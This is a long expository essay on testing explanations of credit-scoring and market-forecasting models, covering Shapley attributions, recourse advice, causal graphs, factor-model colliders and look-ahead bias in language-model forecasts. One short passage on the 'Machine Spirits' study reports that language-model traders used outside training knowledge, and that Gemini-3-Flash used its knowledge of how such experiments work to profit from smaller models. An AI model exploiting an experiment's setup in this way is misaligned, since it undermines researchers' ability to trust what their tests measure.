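When a model uses several versions of the same information, replacing them one at a time can make all of them look unimportant. Suppose a model takes the highest of three delinquency measures and the applicant is equally bad on all three. Replacing any one of them leaves her score unchanged, but replacing all three might get her approved. If the model adds the measures instead, each replacement has a small effect, and the analyst may underestimate the importance of delinquency as a whole. Blattner and colleagues similarly think the effects in their perturbation results would have been larger if related features had moved together.

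Changing one entry can also create an impossible applicant, as the marginal version of the Shapley value sometimes does. For example, lowering only an applicant's maximum utilisation over the past year may put it below their average utilisation. Blattner and colleagues kept every feature between its lowest and highest values in the data, but this does not prevent the problem, since each value may be ordinary while the combination is impossible. The model may behave strangely on such records, and an attribution may pass or fail the test for that reason.

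Replacing related entries together also makes impossible records less likely, if all the new values come from one real person. The analyst could also count the altered records that break a known rule, for example by having a maximum below the average, and report the results with and without them. If a tool does well only when the impossible records are included, a lender has little reason to rely on it for real applicants. Checking for an error in a single field still requires changing that field alone, even if the resulting record is odd.

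### Models with known reasons

The true reasons for a real model's decisions are seldom known, so Blattner and colleagues could only make relative comparisons. An analyst can avoid this problem by testing the tool on a model whose reasons are known in advance. For example, a lender could copy its scoring program and change the copy to add 20 points of risk for anyone who has moved house in the past six months. A good tool should attribute about 20 extra points to the move for recent movers, relative to a baseline applicant who hasn't moved, and give everyone else nearly the same reasons as before.

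An attribution should also show when a model doesn't use a feature. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement. They explained it with both versions of the Shapley value, adding body mass index, which the model did not have, as a fifth feature. Only the conditional version gave body mass index any credit, which is an error if the explanation is meant to show which inputs the model uses.

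To test an input claim, the analyst has to know what the program uses, so it is safer to edit the program than to plant a pattern in the training data and hope the model learns it. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did. However, the experiment tested whether the attributions found the genes that drove the response, and the model may have relied on a gene that was only correlated with one of them. An attribution that named the correlated gene would have correctly described the model but misidentified what drove the response in the simulated patients.

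Passing such a test shows that the tool can find the kind of reason the analyst planted. A flat 20-point penalty is easy to detect, but the same tool may miss one that applies only to recent movers with high utilisation and a short credit history. The planted reasons should therefore resemble the interactions the lender expects in its real model.

### Stability between similar applicants

Two applicants with nearly identical files would normally expect similar reasons. Large differences can be a sign of noise in the attribution tool, but sometimes they are correct. The model discussed earlier refuses anyone with two late payments or a utilisation above 80%. Suppose one applicant has two late payments and a utilisation of 79%, and another has two late payments and 81%. For the first, the late payments get a Shapley value of 1 and utilisation gets 0. For the second, each gets ½. The attributions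 differ sharply because only the second applicant's utilisation is high enough to cause a refusal. A tool that gave both applicants the same values would be more stable but less accurate.

A stability test should therefore compare the change in the reasons with the change in the model's behaviour. The analyst can make the same replacements in both applicants' data and run the model on each. If the model responds the same way to both but the tool gives them different reasons, the tool is at fault.

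Part of the variation can come from the calculation. Exact Shapley values are often too slow to compute, so software estimates them from a sample of feature combinations, and another sample can put a different feature in fourth place. In a simulation with three features, Chen and colleagues estimated conditional values 20 times at each sample size. The estimates needed larger samples to stabilize when the features were more strongly correlated. A lender can check how much this matters by recalculating the explanation for the same applicant several times. If the fourth and fifth reasons keep changing places, the gap between them is too small to support a claim that only one of them was a principal reason.

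None of these tests should rely entirely on records the vendor selected, because explanations can be manipulated to show almost anything while the model's predictions barely change.

### Asking readers

Some researchers evaluate explanations by showing them to people. In 2025, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority tested how consumers respond to different explanations of AI-assisted credit decisions. Such an experiment can measure whether people understand and trust an explanation, and what they would do after reading it. This matters to lenders because an accurate reason is of little use to an applicant who cannot understand it.

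They measure how readers respond, however, and like plausibility they would not change if the lender replaced its model and kept the old explanations. A perturbation test could reveal the mismatch. Readers can sometimes catch a different kind of error, a mistake in the input data. An applicant who sees "three late payments" in her explanation may know that she has never paid late, which the analyst with access to the model does not know. She still cannot tell whether the recorded late payments affected her score.

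## Testing advice by changing the applicant's circumstances

An analyst can edit just one entry in a file, but an applicant who finds a better job or pays off a debt usually changes several entries at once. She also has to wait months before she can reapply, and by then her expenses or the lender's model may have changed. Testing advice therefore takes longer than testing an attribution and rests on more assumptions.

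### Three kinds of recourse

Researchers use "recourse" for three different kinds of recommendation. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) defines all three. Let x be the applicant's current record, a an action she could take, c the cost of a change, and t a required chance of success, such as 90%.

- A counterfactual explanation is the cheapest record x′ that the model would accept: minimise c(x, x′) subject to the model accepting x′.
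- Causal recourse is the cheapest real action that will probably get her accepted: minimise c(x, a) subject to P(accepted | x, do(a)) ≥ t.
- Improvement-focused recourse is the cheapest real action that will probably make her a good borrower: minimise c(x, a) subject to P(repays | x, do(a)) ≥ t.

For the invented applicant, the nearest record the lender would accept has the same income and a utilisation of 1.0 instead of 1.5, which puts her score at the cut-off of 50. This correctly describes the model, but it does not show her how to lower her utilisation to 1.0.

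The three-step calculation from earlier predicts the effect of a real change. Inferring her expense shock of 0.9, setting her income to the average and recomputing the rest gives a score of 45. A smaller rise in income would be enough, because she needs a utilisation of 1.0 or less, and −0.6 X1 + 0.9 reaches 1.0 when her income is about −0.17. Alternatively, she could move part of her card balance to a relative until her recorded utilisation is 1.0. Either action brings her score to 50, and causal recourse recommends whichever takes less effort, which for most people would be moving the balance. Improvement-focused recourse would reject moving the balance because it leaves her true risk at 75, whereas the higher income lowers it to 50.

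The analyst also has to decide how much effort each change takes. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* uses mortgage data and measures effort as the smallest weighted change that would get an applicant approved. Refused women needed more effort than refused men, even when the model passed standard tests of equal treatment. Adding a penalty for this gap during training more than halved it when the features could change independently. When changing one feature also changed others through a causal model, the penalty cut the gap by over 90%, but the lender's expected losses rose. These effort figures are calculated, and applicants might weigh the same changes quite differently.

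Ignoring side effects can understate the change an applicant needs as well as overstate it. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a lender that approves anyone whose income exceeds their spending by at least 1. An applicant with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5 would need another 0.5 of income if her spending stayed the same. If she spends a share α of any extra income, she needs 0.5/(1 − α), which is 1 when she spends half of it. If she spends all of it, no rise is enough.

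### Predicting the effect from past records

The lender knew the equations in the invented case, but it would have to estimate them for real applicants. Reliable estimates require the right causal graph, including the direction of each arrow, and records of every important common cause, such as the region people live in. They also require enough past applicants who resemble the applicant but have the income she hopes to reach. If there are hardly any, the prediction depends on the shape of curve the analyst chose to fit.

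The three-step calculation also assumes that the applicant's expense shock stays at 0.9, but by the time she reapplies she may have paid her medical bill or received another one. Plečko and colleagues therefore divide the background factors into a part that stays with the person and a part that takes a new random value before the next application. This makes a large difference to the invented applicant's chance of approval, which the table gives assuming that expense shocks follow a bell curve.

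| Her income when she reapplies | Shock stays at 0.9 | New shock, unrelated to the old one |
|---|---|---|
| Still −1 | 0% | 69% |
| Average | 100% | 89% |

With a new shock, raising her income improves her chances of approval by only 20 percentage points, and she would probably be approved if she only waited.

Plečko and colleagues describe the link between the old and new circumstances with a single number, τ (not the feature effect τ used earlier). If τ is 1, a person keeps the same rank among people in similar circumstances, and if it is 0, her new rank doesn't depend on her old one. An analyst cannot estimate τ from records in which each person appears once, so she has to try several values and see how much the answer changes. If the records show the same people before and after they acted, the analyst can estimate τ and test whether the assumed form of the link fits. The method for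 records in which each person appears once also assumes that the redrawn circumstances follow the same distribution as before, which would fail if reapplicants had learned to apply just after paying their card bill.

Even a perfect experiment may not settle what would happen to one person. In another example from Plečko and colleagues, a yes-or-no feature X affects a measure W, and the lender approves anyone whose W is at least 1. In one world, W is X plus a personal factor that is equally likely to be positive or negative. In the other, the factor is added to X when X is 0 and subtracted from X when X is 1. An applicant with X = 0 and W = 0.5 has a factor of 0.5 in both worlds. Changing her X to 1 would give her a W of 1.5 in the first world and 0.5 in the second, so advice to change X would get her approved only in the first. But for each value of X, W has the same distribution across the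 population in both worlds, whether people chose X or an experimenter assigned it.

The calculation for the invented applicant avoids this problem only under the assumption that a medical bill increases card use by the same amount at an average income as at a low one. A lender that has tested its advice in an experiment can accurately report what share of people the advice helped, but it needs an assumption of this kind to promise anything to one applicant.

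### When several graphs fit the data

Often more than one causal graph fits the same records. If income and expense shocks follow bell curves in the invented population, the equation

X1 = −0.6 X2 + v,

where v has a variance of 0.64 and is independent of utilisation, fits the lender's data exactly as well as the true one. The arrow now runs from card use to income, perhaps because some employers check credit records. Under this graph, raising the applicant's income would leave her utilisation at 1.5 and her score at 75.

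*Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with a mortgage applicant. The data fit a causal graph in which savings reduce debt as well as they fit one in which debt prevents saving, and the easiest action under each graph fails under the other. Setting both savings and debt takes slightly more effort but works under either graph. Once the applicant sets both herself, neither depends on the other, so it no longer matters which graph is right.

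Li and colleagues' strict method searches for the easiest action that succeeds under every graph that fits. A relaxed version requires success under only a chosen share of those graphs. They tested both on simulated people, using equations they knew to be true. In the hardest case, with 20 features in a chain and 20 graphs that fit, the relaxed version required success under 80% of the graphs.

| Method | People given advice, out of 1,000 | Advice that worked |
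|---|---|---|
| Strict | 341 | 251 |
| Relaxed | 436 | 184 |

The relaxed method advised more people but helped fewer of them, because its advice was allowed to fail under four graphs, and the true graph could be one of them. All 436 of its recommendations passed a second check on fresh samples from the fitted models, so a vendor could truthfully report a 100% success rate even though 58% of the advice was wrong.

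The results also depended on what applicants could change. On partly artificial loan data with four possible graphs, the strict method found advice for 94% of applicants when they could change their savings directly, and almost all of it worked. When they could not, it found advice for only 20%. With four more graphs to satisfy, it found advice for only 2% (19 of 1,000 people). In this case the relaxed method, which required success under only half of the graphs, found advice for 202 people and helped more of them than the strict method did. Li and colleagues assume that the analyst starts with the correct family of graphs and that there are no hidden common causes, but a lender cannot safely assume either.

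This kind of robustness applies only to the score. Moving a card balance until utilisation is 1.0 would get the hypothetical applicant approved under both of her graphs, because it directly changes the only input the model uses. It is the safest advice for her score, but it doesn't improve her ability to repay.

Other methods try to estimate each feature's effect on the real outcome without requiring the analyst to supply a graph. One is FADO, the network that Flaxman and colleagues trained on artificial datasets. They compared it with several alternatives on new artificial data, measuring how closely each method's estimates correlated with the true effects.

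| Artificial data with five features | SHAP | LiNGAM | FADO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear effects, bell-curve noise | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Linear effects, other noise | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Effects produced by a neural network | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| Hidden confounders | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

LiNGAM is an older method that assumes linear effects, noise that is not normally distributed, and no hidden confounders. It performs almost perfectly when these assumptions hold but poorly when they fail. FADO works on more kinds of data, but it was trained on similar kinds, so the comparison somewhat favors it.

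Flaxman and colleagues then tested FADO against real outcomes. Across 124 randomised trials, FADO's estimates of the treatment effect had a correlation of 0.85 with the trials' own results, compared with 0.96 for a method designed for that task. Because these trials assigned treatment at random, they do not show whether FADO can handle the confounding in a lender's records. In a marketing experiment, they added a column made from the outcome plus random noise. Changing that column could not affect the outcome, but FADO estimated that it had a large effect. A lender's data could easily contain a similar column, such as an account status updated after the default. Flaxman and colleagues recommend FADO for ranking features but not for measuring the size of their effects, which a lender needs to know to set terms.

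### When many applicants follow the same advice

Advice can also fail because people follow it. Suppose many refused applicants move card balances until their recorded utilisation is 1.0, and the lender approves them. If they make up half of the borrowers at that level and have a true risk of 75, while the other half have the usual 50, the average risk is 62.5. A model retrained on these borrowers would refuse everybody with a utilisation of 1.0, including people who had never moved a balance. If the same applicants had raised their incomes instead, a utilisation of 1.0 would still have meant a risk of 50, and the advice would still have worked.

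König and colleagues study when advice survives this kind of retraining. In their example, a company screens job applicants for programming ability. A master's degree is a cause of ability, and activity on the code-sharing site GitHub is an effect of it. If the company advises people to increase their GitHub activity, they can use tools that post automatic updates, and the activity stops predicting ability. They prove that, with no hidden confounders, advice can fail only if it tells people to change an effect of the outcome, or if such an effect influenced the decision or the advice. The proof does not cover the invented lender, whose data omit the medical bill, but the mechanism is much the same.

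Second, even advice to change a real cause can fail. In one of the paper's constructed cases, 55% of applicants with a degree are qualified. The company refuses people who have neither a degree nor GitHub activity. These people tend to have little ability to work independently, which the company does not record. If they all earned a degree, only 18% of them would be qualified, but they would look the same as the other graduates with GitHub activity. Once they made up 20% of the training data, the retrained model would refuse everyone with that record.

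In simulations, advice to change the effects of an outcome rather than its causes lowered acceptance once the model was retrained. König and colleagues tested advice only on simulated applicants, in five artificial settings and one based on college admissions data, where the model predicted first-year grades. They fitted a causal model to the admissions data using a graph from earlier research, simulated students who followed the advice, and retrained the predictor. With counterfactual explanations and causal recourse, acceptance among those who had followed the advice fell by nearly 80%. With improvement-focused recourse, it did not change in any of the six settings. The design favoured this contrast because the paper made effects easier to change than causes so that the methods would give different advice.

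*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* reports a similar simulation using records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, reduced to six features, and partly artificial loan data with seven features. Simulated clients respond to each model, and the lender repeatedly retrains on the results. The model settled within a few rounds on the Taiwan data, however strongly clients responded, but never settled on the loan data when responses were strong. On both datasets, the stronger the responses, the further a model that ignored them fell behind one that allowed for them. However, the target in the Taiwan data was a score from a logistic regression, not the clients' actual repayment, and the researchers supplied the causal graph. The simulation can therefore show how retraining might go wrong, but not how often it does at a real lender.

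Advice can fail even if the lender never retrains its model. If the lender can fund only a fixed number of loans and gives them to the highest-scoring applicants, everyone who improves also raises the threshold for the others. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) illustrates this with candidates who raise their scores to about 0.51, as advised, and are rejected anyway because the threshold has risen. In *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, Jabbari (2026) has the lender choose both whom to advise and what target score to give them. In experiments on synthetic and real datasets, personal targets could make the advice more reliable but required more effort from applicants, while a single target for everyone generally balanced reliability and effort better if moderate reliability was enough.

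One precaution is to recommend a larger change than the current model requires. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), an empirical study of 36 datasets, examines how this can harm applicants. With a low safety margin, an applicant can choose among many different actions, and a higher margin removes some of them. She also has to make the extra effort, although the lender decides when to change the model.

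### Following up real applicants

To test a score claim, a lender can give refused applicants advice and score them again later. It should use both the model that refused them and the current one. Otherwise, it will not know whether the advice failed or the model changed.

A high approval rate among applicants who return does not show that the advice worked. If the invented applicant's expense shock does not persist, she has a 69% chance of approval without doing anything, so a lender that counted approvals would credit its advice with many recoveries that would have happened anyway. The lender can avoid this by choosing at random who receives the advice and comparing the two groups' approval rates. The difference may be small. If a quarter of those advised raised their income to the average, and this added 20 percentage points to their chance of approval, the groups would differ by only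 5 points. The lender would need well over a thousand people in each group to detect that reliably.

The test also has to track applicants who do not reapply. Plečko and colleagues can correct for their absence if the decision to return depends only on recorded features. But an applicant may well return because she no longer owes a medical bill that the lender never recorded.

The same follow-up can show whether the advice improved anything besides the score. König and colleagues prove that, for records the original model accepted, retraining leaves the best prediction unchanged if and only if knowing that an applicant acted on advice does not help predict her outcome. A lender can check this by comparing borrowers who reached a given record by following its advice with borrowers who had the same record without following it. If the advised borrowers default more often, the advice has probably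 taught people to raise their scores by moving balances or doing something similar.

The best evidence for an outcome claim comes from changing the factor itself at random. Lenders have done this with loan terms, as in the Mexican and South African experiments described earlier. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) reports a more recent field experiment that compared types of pawnshop contract and observed loans for 235 to 338 days. Borrowers assigned to structured payments received a calendar of monthly amounts and faced a fee of 2% of the monthly payment if they paid late.

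To make sure borrowers understood the terms, staff in the pawnshop study spent three to five minutes explaining the contract, asked each client to explain it back, and corrected any mistakes. A test of advice needs the same step, because if nobody changes their behaviour, the lender needs to know whether the advice was wrong or misunderstood.

Nobody can assign incomes or job losses to borrowers in this way, so researchers look for events that come close, such as the mass layoffs in the Mexican study. The results apply to the people the event affected. A worker who loses her job when a factory closes may cope differently from one who leaves because of illness, so a lender that used the first case to advise about the second would also be assuming that the two cope similarly.

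These experiments tested loan terms or events in borrowers' lives, not a model's explanation of its decision. Evidence that lower interest rates reduce default does not show that the reason given for a particular refusal is correct. A lender could test its model's explanations by basing advice on them and assigning that advice to applicants at random.

### Refused applicants who leave no repayment record

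A lender that cannot run an experiment may try to learn the effects of income or debt from its existing loans. But those loans went only to applicants it accepted, and this selection can hide an effect completely.

Suppose half of a lender's applicants have high incomes and half have low incomes. High-income applicants default 5% of the time. So do the half of low-income applicants whose relatives would help with the payments, while the other half default 25% of the time. A loan officer accepts everyone with a high income, but accepts people with a low income only if the interview convinces her that relatives would help, which she does not record. Both income groups among the lender's borrowers therefore default 5% of the time, and an analyst studying those borrowers would conclude that income makes no difference. If the lender accepted all applicants, 5% of the high-income group and 15%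 of the low-income group would default.

The mistake matters most for the people the lender refused. None of them has relatives who would help, and a higher income might cut their risk from 25% to 5%, but the analyst would tell them that earning more is pointless. Collecting more loans under the same policy or testing the model on other accepted borrowers would not correct the error, because all of these borrowers would have gone through the same interview.

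Without assumptions about the applicants it refused, the lender can only estimate the default rate for low-income applicants within a wide range. It accepted half of them, and 5% of those defaulted. The rate for the whole group could therefore be as low as 2.5%, if none of the refused applicants would have defaulted, or as high as 52.5%, if all of them would have. An analyst can narrow this range by assuming that refused applicants behave like accepted ones with the same records, but that assumption is false in this example.

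The lender could instead approve a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse. With 200 loans, it should expect about 50 defaults and would learn the group's default rate to within roughly 6 percentage points, which is enough to show that these people are far riskier than its existing low-income borrowers. But it would still observe people only at their current incomes, so to learn how a raise would affect them, it would also need to know what else differs between the two income groups.

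## Testing explanations of market forecasts

Suppose a model forecasts a loss for a fund and the explanation is that bond yields are rising. An analyst can repeatedly test this as an input claim, about how the yield entry affects the forecast, by changing the entry and running the model again. Her clients will probably read it as an outcome claim, about how yields affect returns. She has very little evidence to test that claim with, because she cannot rerun last March with higher yields in the way that a lender can approve 200 applicants it would normally refuse and see how many default.

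One problem is that the market has only one history. The worked case on style factors mentioned at the start used 100 months of data. If a factor's return has a volatility of 4% a month, its average over 100 months has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. The analyst could not tell a true average of 0.25% a month, or about 3% a year, from zero. She would need about 85 years of data for that average to be twice its standard error, and over that time the companies, rules and investors would all have changed. Studying more shares helps less than studying more borrowers, because shares tend to rise and fall together.

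Testing the claim by trading on it can also change the result. A large fund that buys cheap shares to see whether they rise will itself push up their prices. The fund could randomise its own orders to measure this effect, but it cannot randomise interest rates or company profits.

### A coefficient with no effect behind it

An explanation can describe a forecasting model perfectly and still be wrong about the market. Let X be a trait of a share, R its return over the month, and e random noise. All three are independent, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so X has no effect on R. A third variable, C, depends on all of them:

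C = X + R + e.

C is a collider, a variable that two others both affect. For example, a company's quality rating is a collider if it depends on both the company's book-to-market ratio (its accounting value divided by its market value) and its share returns (López de Prado and Zoonekynd, 2025, *Causality and Factor Investing*).

Suppose an analyst regresses R on X and C. The coefficients a (for X) and b (for C) have to reproduce the covariances of R with each variable:

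- for X: 0 = a + b
- for C: 1 = a + 3b

The solution is b = ½ and a = −½, so the model's forecast is (C − X)/2. X gets a negative coefficient because subtracting it from C leaves the return plus the noise. If C and X are both 2, the return and the noise add up to 0, and the best guess for the return is 0. If C is 2 and X is 0, they add up to 2, and the best guess for the return is 1.

For the share with X = 2 and C = 2, the marginal Shapley values are −1 for X and +1 for C. According to these values, replacing X with its average of 0 should raise the forecast by 1. It does, so the input claim is exactly right. The outcome claim is false because changing X in the market would not change the return. The score claim is also false because a real rise in X would raise C by the same amount, leaving the forecast, (R + e)/2, unchanged.

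The usual checks on a forecasting model would not reveal the problem. Adding C raises the share of return variance the regression explains from zero to a half. In a backtest, which applies a strategy to past data, an analyst who sized her positions by the forecast would find an annual Sharpe ratio (average return divided by volatility) of about 2 if the variables are normally distributed. But C contains the month's return, so she would not know C when she had to trade. If the months are independent, using last month's C instead would give her an average profit of zero.

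### The causal criticism of factor models

Marcos López de Prado, who heads quantitative research at the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, argues that such errors are widespread in factor models, which explain share returns by traits that many shares have. In *Causal Factor Investing* (2022), he writes that virtually all journal articles in the field report associations and propose no experiments that could refute a causal mechanism. *The Case for Causal Factor Investing* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2024) adds that estimates of what a factor earns are unbiased only if the model is correctly specified. Choosing the right specification requires a causal graph, but researchers usually choose the specification that explains the most variance.

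López de Prado and Zoonekynd call the result a "factor mirage". It can come from omitting a confounder or including a collider, and correcting for the number of models a researcher has tried fixes neither error. They consider colliders especially dangerous because including one can reverse the sign of a coefficient, leading investors to buy what they should sell.

The evidence comes from 85 Barra models, commercial models of share risk. The researchers used an algorithm to infer a causal graph from the daily returns of each model's factors, then combined the graphs, keeping the arrows that appeared in at least a third of them. They then looked for cases where adding a collider to a regression changed a coefficient's sign. In the model for India, residual volatility had a coefficient of 0.082 in a regression explaining the liquidity factor. Adding beta, which measures sensitivity to the whole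 market, changed the coefficient to −0.036 and raised the adjusted R² from 0.7% to 7.7%.

López de Prado and Zoonekynd list 26 such reversals, but these form 13 pairs with identical figures, each pair from the long-term and short-term versions of the same model. In nine of the 13 pairs, the reversed coefficient is smaller than 0.004 in absolute value, and the list gives no standard errors, so some of the reversals may be noise. The "correct" coefficients also depend on a graph that the algorithm inferred from returns and that nobody has checked by intervention. The list is good evidence that the choice of control variables can change a coefficient's sign, but weaker evidence that the reversed signs are wrong. It also does not measure how much the reversed signs cost investors.

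In a direct reply, *Is Causality Necessary for Efficient Portfolios?* (Rodriguez Dominguez, 2025) argues that an investor can build a good portfolio without knowing any causes. Suppose a hidden factor affects returns with strength γ and has a correlation of δ with the factor the investor can see, whose own effect is β. Both factors have a variance of 1. A regression that omits the hidden factor estimates

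β + γδ.

With β = 0.4, δ = 0.6 and γ = −0.5, the estimate is 0.1, which is much too small but has the right sign. The sign would reverse only if γ were below about −0.67. Rodriguez Dominguez also shows that, in standard portfolio theory, the Sharpe ratio is proportional to how well the predicted returns align with the true expected ones. A portfolio built on half-aligned predictions gets half the best possible ratio, so errors reduce performance gradually.

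This is a sound objection to the idea that only causal models can make money. If a common cause moves a shipping index in March and share prices in April, the index is worth trading on even though it affects nothing. But the formal results on bias concern omitted variables, and alignment fails completely in the collider example. Once C is unavailable, the remaining signal, −X/2, has no relation to future returns. An investor still has to find out whether her signal is aligned, and a backtest that includes a collider will mislead her. A manager who cuts a position because she expects yields to rise also needs to know what effect that rise will have, which alignment on past data does not establish.

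Polakow, Gebbie and Flint (2023), in *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance*, object to the causal programme because investors' beliefs move prices and prices change beliefs. Unless somebody intervenes, data from a market in which interest in a share drives its price, with feedback, may look the same as data from one in which the price drives the interest. They conclude that causal inference in finance is mostly limited to explaining the past. They simulate two linked quantities with equations from ecology and find that, at some settings, even somebody who knows the equations cannot easily predict one quantity from the other. The simulation shows that such markets are possible, but not how closely real markets resemble them. Polakow and colleagues still recommend causal graphs for making assumptions explicit.

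*Backtests, Causality, and Model Risk in Quantitative Investing* (2026), a CFA Institute blog post, suggests that researchers ask separately whether a signal is predictive, what mechanism could produce the relationship, and how using the signal might change the market. Explanations of forecasts rarely address the third question, although a fund that trades on a forecast at scale will depend on the answer.

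### Natural experiments

Sometimes an event changes one factor for reasons unrelated to the others, as a mass layoff does for borrowers. Membership of a share index provides one such natural experiment. Russell, an index company, used to rank US companies by market value once a year, putting the largest 1,000 in one index and the next 2,000 in another. Companies just above and just below the cutoff are almost the same size. But index funds weight each company by its share of the index's total value, so they buy far more of the largest company in the lower index than of the smallest company in the upper one.

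The economists Yen-Cheng Chang, Harrison Hong and Inessa Liskovich used this rule in a 2015 study to compare companies just above and just below the line. They estimated that joining the lower index raised a company's share price by about 5% in the month of the change. Small chance differences in ranking decide which side these companies fall on, so differences in their prospects are unlikely to explain the price difference. A researcher can check the design by pretending that the line lies at rank 900, where no jump in price should appear.

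An analyst could compare this estimate with her model's attributions. If they assign 1 point of the forecast to index membership for a company that has just crossed the cutoff, they may still describe the model correctly, but she should not report that point as the effect of joining the index. If they assign 5 points, she has evidence that the attribution matches the effect, but only for this feature, for companies near the cutoff, and in the years of the study.

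The economists Robin Greenwood and Marco Sammon found that joining the S&P 500, another index of large US companies, raised a share's price by more than 7% on average in the 1990s but by less than 1% in the 2010s. A committee chooses the members of the S&P 500, so this comparison isolates the effect of joining less well than the Russell one. Still, it suggests that an estimate from a natural experiment can be correct for the years it covers but no longer hold.

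Changes in rules can provide an even better test when a regulator applies them to only some companies. In 2005, the US Securities and Exchange Commission suspended certain limits on short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less) for every third company on a list ranked by trading volume. The other companies served as a comparison group. However, regulators choose experiments that interest them, and central banks will not raise interest rates for only a random group of companies. When many researchers use the same rule change to study different outcomes, some will appear to respond to it by chance.

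### Placebos, separate periods and simulated markets

An analyst with no natural experiment can still look for signs that an explanation is wrong. She can add a placebo, such as a column of random numbers, then retrain the model and recompute the attributions. If the random column ranks above bond yields, she has no reason to trust the attribution to yields. She should try many random columns, because about one in 20 will look statistically significant by chance.

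A placebo test detects when a model has fitted noise, but not when it has included a collider. In the invented market, a random column would get a coefficient close to zero, while the coefficient of X, estimated on 100 months of data, would be almost six standard errors from zero. A more useful check in this market is to find out when each input becomes known and to replace any value published after the trade with the last value available before it. Replacing C this way also brings the coefficient of X down to about zero.

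She can also fit the model separately to different periods. This would not expose the collider either, as long as the equations stay the same, because the coefficient of X would be −½ in every period. Now suppose that C begins to fall with X instead of rising, so that C = −X + R + e. The coefficient of X becomes +½, although X has no effect on returns in either period. López de Prado and Zoonekynd suggest that shifts like this explain why the estimated rewards for some factors seem to change over time. But the effect of joining an index also changed, and that effect was probably real. An unstable coefficient is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not settle whether the feature has an effect.

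In a simulated market, the analyst can compare an explanation with the true causes because she wrote them. The invented market is a small example, and a fund should test any attribution tool on it before using the tool to make claims about outcomes. A simulation can also include traders who respond to one another. In *Machine Spirits* (2026), language models trade in an experimental market designed so that prices depend on what all the traders expect. An experimenter could change one trader's expectations and observe the effect on the price, which is hardly possible on a real exchange.

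The results apply to real markets only if the simulation resembles them. Another difficulty is that most of the leading models in *Machine Spirits* showed some sign of using information from their training that the experimenters had not given them. Gemini-3-Flash used information about how such experiments work to profit from five smaller models. This outside information did not appear to drive the main results, but a model's forecasts may have depended on more than the prices it was shown.

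### Forecasts by models that already know the outcome

The problem is worse with historical news. On 28 July 2020, the camera company Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave the language model Llama-3.3-70B only the company's name, its ticker and the date of the rise, and asked whether the price went up or down, with "unknown" as a permitted answer. The model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. If an analyst also gave the model the headline about the loan, it might forecast a rise and cite the loan as the reason, but she could not tell whether the headline had affected the forecast.

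Gao and colleagues used this question to measure recall, as the sum of the probabilities the model gave to "up" and "down". Average recall was well above zero for dates before the model's training data ended in December 2023, and almost zero for later dates. They then tested whether the model's rating of headlines predicted the next day's return better when recall was high. Overall, each step up the model's scale, from bad to neutral to good news, was associated with a return 0.21 percentage points higher. When recall was one standard deviation higher, this difference grew by 0.067 points, or about a third.

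This suggests that memory inflates the apparent skill, but a model may also remember the biggest stories best, and headlines about those stories may be more informative anyway. Gao and colleagues point out that the link between recall and accuracy disappeared in 2024, after the training data ended. That supports their interpretation, although recall was then so close to zero that it probably varied little, which would make a link hard to detect. Their second test used company earnings calls to predict investment spending two quarters ahead, and the same increase in recall strengthened the forecast by about 12%.

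Another approach is to hide the company's identity. In *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, Glasserman and Lin (2023) replaced company and product names in headlines with "Blahblahblah" and asked GPT-3.5 whether the news was good or bad. They simulated buying after good news and selling short after bad news, ignoring trading costs. The table gives the average daily returns in hundredths of a percentage point.

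| Headlines | Period | Names shown | Names hidden | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected from the web | Within training data (2015 to September 2021) | 25.1 | 31.0 | 0.066 |
| Collected from the web | After training data (October 2021 to 2022) | 16.3 | 11.1 | 0.23 |
| Thomson Reuters | Within training data | 10.7 | 13.8 | 0.017 |
| Thomson Reuters | After training data | 6.1 | 12.2 | 0.064 |

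Hiding the names raised the model's profits within the training period, whereas it should have lowered them if the model had just recalled the next day's returns. Glasserman and Lin attribute the rise to distraction, meaning that general knowledge about a company interferes with how the model reads a headline. For example, when Pfizer agreed to buy Allergan, GPT-3.5 called the news bad for Allergan if it saw the name and good if it did not. Allergan's shares rose 6% at first, but the deal collapsed six months later, and the model may have learned about the collapse in training.

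The comparison measures only the net result of recall and distraction. A difference of −3.1 in the Reuters data could mean that recall added 1 and distraction subtracted 4.1, or that recall added 10 and distraction subtracted 13.1. The higher profits with hidden names therefore do not show that recall was unimportant. Hiding a company's name also may not conceal its identity. In a headline about Microsoft, the procedure replaced "Microsoft" and "Xbox" but left the name of the video game *Halo Infinite*.

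*From Knowing to Doing* (2026) describes a benchmark for trading agents that hides share tickers, dates, both or neither, to separate a model's memory of companies from its memory of periods. It also masks the results of data searches, so an agent in the fully masked version never receives a real ticker or date. The benchmark leaves returns unchanged to preserve the signal, so a model might still recognise the spring of 2020 from a sudden crash followed by a fast recovery.

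The cleanest solution is to test a model only on events after its training ended. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the impressive backtested returns of most trading agents vanish after that date. But the test period must restart with each new model, and a few months of returns contain little information.

### LiveTradeBench

*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested agents live, so they could not already know the outcomes. From 18 August to 24 October 2025, 21 language models received current prices and news. Each model divided one portfolio among 15 US shares and cash, and another among contracts on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. The models also wrote a rationale for each allocation. All 21 made money on the shares over the 50 trading days, but 17 lost money on Polymarket.

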